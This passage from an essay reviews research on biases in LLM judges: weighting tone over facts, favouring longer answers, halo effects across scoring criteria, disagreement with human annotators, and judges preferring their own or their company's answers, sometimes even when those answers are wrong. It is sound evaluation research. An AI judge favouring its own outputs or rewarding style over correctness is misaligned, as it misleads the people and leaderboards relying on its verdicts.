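This judge appeared to give tone seven times as much weight as factual accuracy, but the changes to tone and to facts were not equally large. In one long answer about building a chatbot, the factual error was a single line saying that data should be formatted inconsistently, while the sarcasm ran through every paragraph. Most users would also reject an assistant that mocked them, even if its facts were right.

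The loss from shortening is harder to justify, because the judge's instructions listed conciseness as a virtue and said not to favour longer answers. The rewriting model was instructed to remove tips and commentary, so the shortened answers lost some useful detail along with the padding. But it is hard to believe that this harmed them nearly five times as much as getting an important fact wrong.

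The judge did not reward every kind of decoration. In another experiment, adding references to a model's answers cut its score by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

### Five criteria or one overall impression?

In a test reported in *Style Outweighs Substance*, judges' overall scores correlated more strongly with style than with correctness, even though the judges scored the two separately. Four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each gave an overall verdict and a verdict on each of five criteria. Across the models being compared, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

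*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on Arena-Hard with four mostly different judges. Most pairs of criteria ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.93. A judge would produce this result if it formed one overall impression and then chose five scores to match. Campbell and Fiske described this failure of discriminant validity in schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates. If the judges here did this, the correctness score would add little protection against a well-liked style.

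Real differences in quality could also make the criteria agree. If better models write answers that are more correct, more complete and better expressed, even a perfectly careful judge would rank the models in much the same order on all three. Averaging over 500 questions strengthens the agreement, because it evens out the cases in which a clumsy answer is right or an elegant one is wrong.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues analysed 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o and found that one common factor accounted for 41% of the variance in the five scores. The correctness, completeness and style scores depended on it about equally, but correctness was also substantially linked to a second, smaller factor. These results imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the correctness and style scores for single answers. This judge could separate the two to some extent, but rankings built on averages would hide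 most of the difference. A researcher could settle the matter by adding factual errors to some answers and checking whether the correctness score falls while the style score stays the same.

The criteria also failed to explain many individual verdicts. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* reports that the judges' own five scores left 26% of the variance in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 91% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The judges may have relied on something outside the list, or their verdicts may have been partly random, as Yorke's reruns would suggest. Converting GPT-4o mini's judgements into leaderboard scores removed almost all of the unexplained variance, which made the leaderboard look far more orderly than the verdicts behind it.

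Judges in this study usually scored all five criteria in one reply, which could have encouraged them to give matching marks. Scoring each criterion in a separate request changed the marks a great deal but left the models in the same order. By contrast, Wu and Aji (2025) found in *Style Over Substance* that rating different qualities separately improved LLM evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to evaluations by crowd workers.

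### Do people make the same choices?

An LLM judge's preference for long answers would matter less on a preference leaderboard if the public shared it. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve LLM judges with trained annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Both groups assessed relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%. People therefore shared most of this preference, but the judges exaggerated it. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people was close to zero when the answers' lengths differed by less than a quarter, and 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. The gap also varied by criterion, from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness. In Hindi and Yoruba, the judges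 chose the longer answer slightly less often than people did.

These were ordinary answers, so the longer one may often have contained more useful content. Mikhailov and colleagues make the same point, and their figures do not measure how much either group would reward length alone.

Annotators saw no difference in truthfulness in 72.4% of the pairs but called overall quality a tie in only 13.8%. In most comparisons, then, they had an overall preference that truthfulness could not explain. Relevance, completeness and style could often have decided the result, though this doesn't mean that annotators ignored truthfulness, since they usually saw no difference in it to reward. In about a tenth of the pairs, they preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another, so they did not always judge every criterion by the same overall impression.

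The judges called far fewer ties than the human annotators did. The five best judges also agreed more with one another (kappa of 0.46) than with the annotators (0.28). Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed, most often by calling a tie. But only one person labelled each pair, and a second checked the work, so some of the disagreement may come from the annotators.

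### Justified and unjustified self-preference

LLM judges often favour their own answers. They may be rewarding a familiar style, or a strong model may be correctly judging that its answers are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated these possibilities by using tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems, MMLU's multiple-choice questions and a set of programming exercises. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

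The more accurate a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. Across the eleven models, those that answered more accurately also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for MMLU and 0.90 for programming.

Among pairs with exactly one right answer, Qwen2.5 72B, the strongest of the eleven models, was correct in 97% of the mathematics problems where it chose its own answer. The largest Llama model was correct in 95%. On the other two tasks, the figures for these large models were between 81% and 89%. Most of their self-preference was therefore justified.

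Yet when Qwen's own mathematics answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two findings are compatible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose only the judge's answer is right on 95 problems, and only the other answer is right on five. If the judge chooses its own answer on 93 of the 95 and on four of the five, then 93 of its 97 votes for itself are justified, but it chooses wrongly on four of the five problems where the other answer is right.

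Chen and colleagues call this second behaviour harmful self-preference, though it may have nothing to do with style. A model that makes an algebra error when solving a problem will probably accept the same error when judging a solution, whoever wrote it. Showing the judge the same mistake in another model's words would be a useful control. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict chose their own wrong answers less often, and models trained for long reasoning did so least, which suggests that repeated errors explain at least part of the behaviour.

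PRIMEAPE gives better evidence that judges prefer a familiar style, because it compares each judge with both people and unrelated judges. In nine of twelve combinations, a judge favoured answers from its own company's models by 5 to 11 percentage points more than expected. The average effect was 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety. The exceptions were GPT-4o mini, which favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked down those of an older GPT-4, and Llama 3.3, which rated its own answers slightly lower than expected.

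Soumik's study includes 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same question with matched instructions about depth and style. The judges' preferences varied and did not consistently split by company. Matching the instructions may have removed some of what makes each model recognisable. The two models may also have differed in accuracy, so these pairs are less well controlled than the markdown ones.

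Either kind of self-preference could help keep a ranking stable, because the judge would favour its own company's models on both old and new questions.

### Which questions leave most to style?

Soumik's markdown pairs give a surprising first answer. The scores below cover ten questions per topic, each in both orders.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
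|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

Formatting mattered most on mathematics and factual questions, where correctness ought to count most. Markdown can make a calculation easier to follow, while headings seldom improve a story. Both answers in each pair had the same content, so the table doesn't show whether judges would accept a wrong answer for better formatting. Chen and colleagues' mathematics results suggest that strong judges usually pick the correct solution when the two answers differ and the judges can solve the problem themselves.

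Judges have less evidence to rely on when no fact settles which response is better. In PRIMEAPE, their extra preference for length was greatest for naturalness, and their self-preference was greatest for naturalness and overall quality. Conversations among several people may be even harder to judge. A paper on that subject, also titled *Style over Substance*, found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash agreed with people only slightly more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.11 to 0.17. The judges could detect extreme changes of topic, but the paper says they classify style rather than evaluate the discussion.

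Style can influence evaluators as much on very easy or very hard questions as on subjective ones. Every leading model gets the easy questions right, so correctness cannot separate them. If a question is so hard that the evaluator cannot tell which answer is right, correctness may not help either, and the evaluator has to judge by whatever it can see. Correctness should therefore matter most on questions that some models get wrong and the evaluator can check. As top-ranked models improve, fewer of the public's everyday questions are likely to be of that kind.
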